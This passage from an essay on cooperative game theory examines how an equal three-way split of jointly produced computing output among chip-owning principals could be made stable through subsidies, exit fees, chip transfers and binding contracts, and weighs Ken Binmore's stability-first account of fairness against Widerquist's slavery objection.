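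The cheapest payment may even go to someone outside the group that the funder wants to preserve. Suppose that in the majority game a funder wants A and B to work together and doesn't mind whether C joins them. If the funder pays only A and B, C can tempt either of them away unless both receive 1, which requires a subsidy of 1. But if the funder gives C 0.5, and A and B split their output of 1 equally, every pair already has as much as it could make, and the subsidy is only 0.5. C gets the money because it could disrupt the arrangement, regardless of what it contributes or needs.

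### Making it costly to leave

An agreement can also survive because leaving is expensive. The epsilon-core, written ε-core, contains the divisions of v(N) from which no coalition would gain more than ε by leaving:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than the full group.

Under equal division, A gets 2.7 less than its worth, and A and B together get 14.3 less than theirs. Equal division is therefore in the ε-core if ε is at least 14.3.

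*Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) uses a version of the stability condition that allows a tolerance of ε per coalition member. In its two-party example, each party could manage alone for 4, but the joint plan costs 9. A subsidy of 1 would reduce their payments to 4 each, or each party could accept paying 0.5 more than it would alone. In the computing example, equal division needs an ε of 7.2 per member. Equal division would be stable if leaving cost each principal at least 7.2, whether from the expense of moving staff and data or from an exit fee in the contract.

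But an exit fee protects whatever division is in force, as does a charter that makes departing principals forfeit their chips. A fee of 7.2 would make even (98, 2, 0) stable, so the contract should specify when the fee applies. For example, the principals might agree that anyone can leave without paying if the others stop honouring equal division.

A narrower restriction would also help C. If each principal could leave alone but no two could leave and work together, A would still need 36, but A and B could no longer insist on 81 as a pair. The most equal stable division would be (36, 32, 32), which gives C 32 instead of 19, so most of C's loss comes from A and B being able to leave as a team. The restriction would be hard to enforce if A and B could leave separately and then cooperate in secret.

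The principals could go further and bind themselves to equal division permanently. A and B have little reason to sign such a contract once they know they can get 81 together, but they might have signed it earlier if each principal had thought it was equally likely to end up in any of the three positions. Equal division gives each of them 33.3 for certain, while (40.5, 40.5, 19) gives the same amount on average with a one-in-three chance of getting only 19. Anyone who dislikes risk would choose the contract. Dutta and Ray also have people choose a rule before they learn their holdings, but they assume that people will break the rule later if they would gain by it. The contract is therefore useful only if a court or another authority can stop A and B from withdrawing their chips.

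### Changing holdings beforehand

The third approach is to change what the principals could take with them if they left. If A transferred 8.4 percent of the chips to C, then A, B and C would hold 51.6, 30 and 18.4 percent. A and B could make only about 66.6 together, slightly less than they receive under equal division. The transfer would remove C's entire loss of 14.3, and nobody would have to pay a subsidy each time the system produced something.

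A would probably refuse, because its share under Dutta and Ray's method would fall from 40.5 to 33.3. As with redistribution among the labs, the transfer would have to be complete before A had a chance to leave with its original chips. Whether the transfer would be just depends on how A acquired those chips.

An outsider could avoid that dispute by giving C new chips. Suppose A, B and C own 60, 30 and 10 chips, and a donor gives C another 10.2. The joint system's output rises from 100 to about 121.5, which gives each principal 40.5 under equal division. A and B can still make 81 by leaving, but they now receive the same amount by staying. Compared with the most equal stable division of the original 100, they lose nothing and C's share more than doubles. The subsidy of 21.5 achieves the same result, but here the system itself produces the extra output. Which option is cheaper depends on the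 price of chips and how long they last.

### Binmore's case for putting stability first

The economist Ken Binmore thinks any serious proposal for a society has to pass a test of stability before anyone asks whether it is fair. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) describes a social contract as a set of common understandings that people use to coordinate their behaviour. Police and judges can't guarantee it from outside, because they are members of the society with interests of their own. A social contract therefore survives only if no one gains by breaking it while the others keep to it.

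In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players receive 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 3, and the partner gets 0. If they play only once, cheating is always better. But if they expect to keep playing indefinitely, a player who cheats gains 1 in that round and may lose 1 in every later round because the partner stops cooperating. Patient players can therefore keep cooperating without an outside enforcer.

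Repeated interaction makes many arrangements stable, including very unequal ones. Binmore argues that fairness evolved as a way to choose among them, much as custom settles which side of the road people drive on. In his view, fairness norms that work "are not substitutes for power", but help determine how people balance it. Widerquist (2009), in a review of Binmore's book *Natural Justice*, summarises the requirements for a good social contract as stability, efficiency and fairness, and agrees that ignoring the first two would be folly.

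This is good advice for someone designing an agreement between A, B and C. Like Vanderschraaf's model of sharing, Binmore's test covers only individuals who break the rules on their own, so it is weaker than the core. The practical lesson is similar, though. A designer who relies on A and B to give up 14.3 out of a sense of justice should at least consider what will happen to C if they don't.

Binmore's account of fairness itself is harder to accept. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006), a fair division gives each person a gain over the status quo proportional to a number representing their social standing or worthiness in that situation. If two people have standings of 2 and 1 and gain 30 by cooperating, the fair shares of the gain are 20 and 10. Binmore expects these numbers to change over time until the fair division matches what the same people would get by bargaining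 with all the power they have. People would then judge the results of unequal power to be fair. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński similarly objects that the supposedly egalitarian outcome may have very little to do with equality.

Widerquist presses the point with the example of slavery. If justice means fulfilling the prevailing social contract, a slave who tries to escape from a stable slave society is acting immorally. Binmore says he would have thought slavery was moral if he had lived in Aristotle's time. Widerquist replies that Binmore's theory commits him to saying that it actually was moral. This seems a decisive objection to defining justice by what works. The practical advice still holds, since an abolitionist also needs to know which reforms will last.

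### Limits that people can change

The advice still requires a judgment about which limits are fixed. Binmore separates the rules of what he calls the game of life, which nobody can break, from laws, which he describes as well-codified conventions that people invent. By that standard, A's ownership of 60 percent of the chips is also a convention. A can make 36 alone only while courts, electricity suppliers and its own staff continue to treat the chips as A's property. The core therefore shows which divisions will hold under current conventions, and others may be possible if the conventions change.

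Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026) make a related point about the mathematics in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*: "Writing down V(c) is itself a modeling decision." They study players who pool their budgets for projects that can't be divided, such as towns that build infrastructure together, and find that the pooling rules can determine whether any stable division exists.

Binmore reasonably replies that conventions can be very hard to change. He asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times. He thinks reformers should first work out which social contracts they could reach by "pushing on whatever levers of power are currently available", and only then ask which is best. He also accepts that enough like-minded people near those levers can change a social contract simply because they want to.

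That is a sensible order for a government deciding what to enact this year. It works less well over longer periods, because people often don't know what is achievable until someone has tried it, and they need a reason to try. Someone who already thinks C should get 33.3 has a reason to look for a donor, a better contract or a transfer of chips, while someone who begins with the core and considers fairness only within it will stop at 19.

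### Accepting a bargain without calling it fair

C can sign an agreement for 19 and still say that 33.3 would be fair. Signing is prudent because C would have only 1 if the others left, but that doesn't affect how much A and B owe C. C may also have good reasons to keep the agreement, since A and B will make plans that depend on it.

C or an arbitrator has to plan around the fact that A and B will probably leave, but A and B can choose to stay. So if equal division is fair, they can't excuse themselves by saying that it is unachievable. They would need to argue that they are entitled to the 81, perhaps because of how they acquired their chips.

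How C describes the bargain also affects what it should do later. Suppose C's share of the chips rises to 18.4 percent, so that equal division becomes stable. If C accepted 19 only because it was the best available offer, which Rawls would call a modus vivendi, it now has good reason to ask for more. C would therefore be wise to insist on a fixed term or a regular review when it signs.
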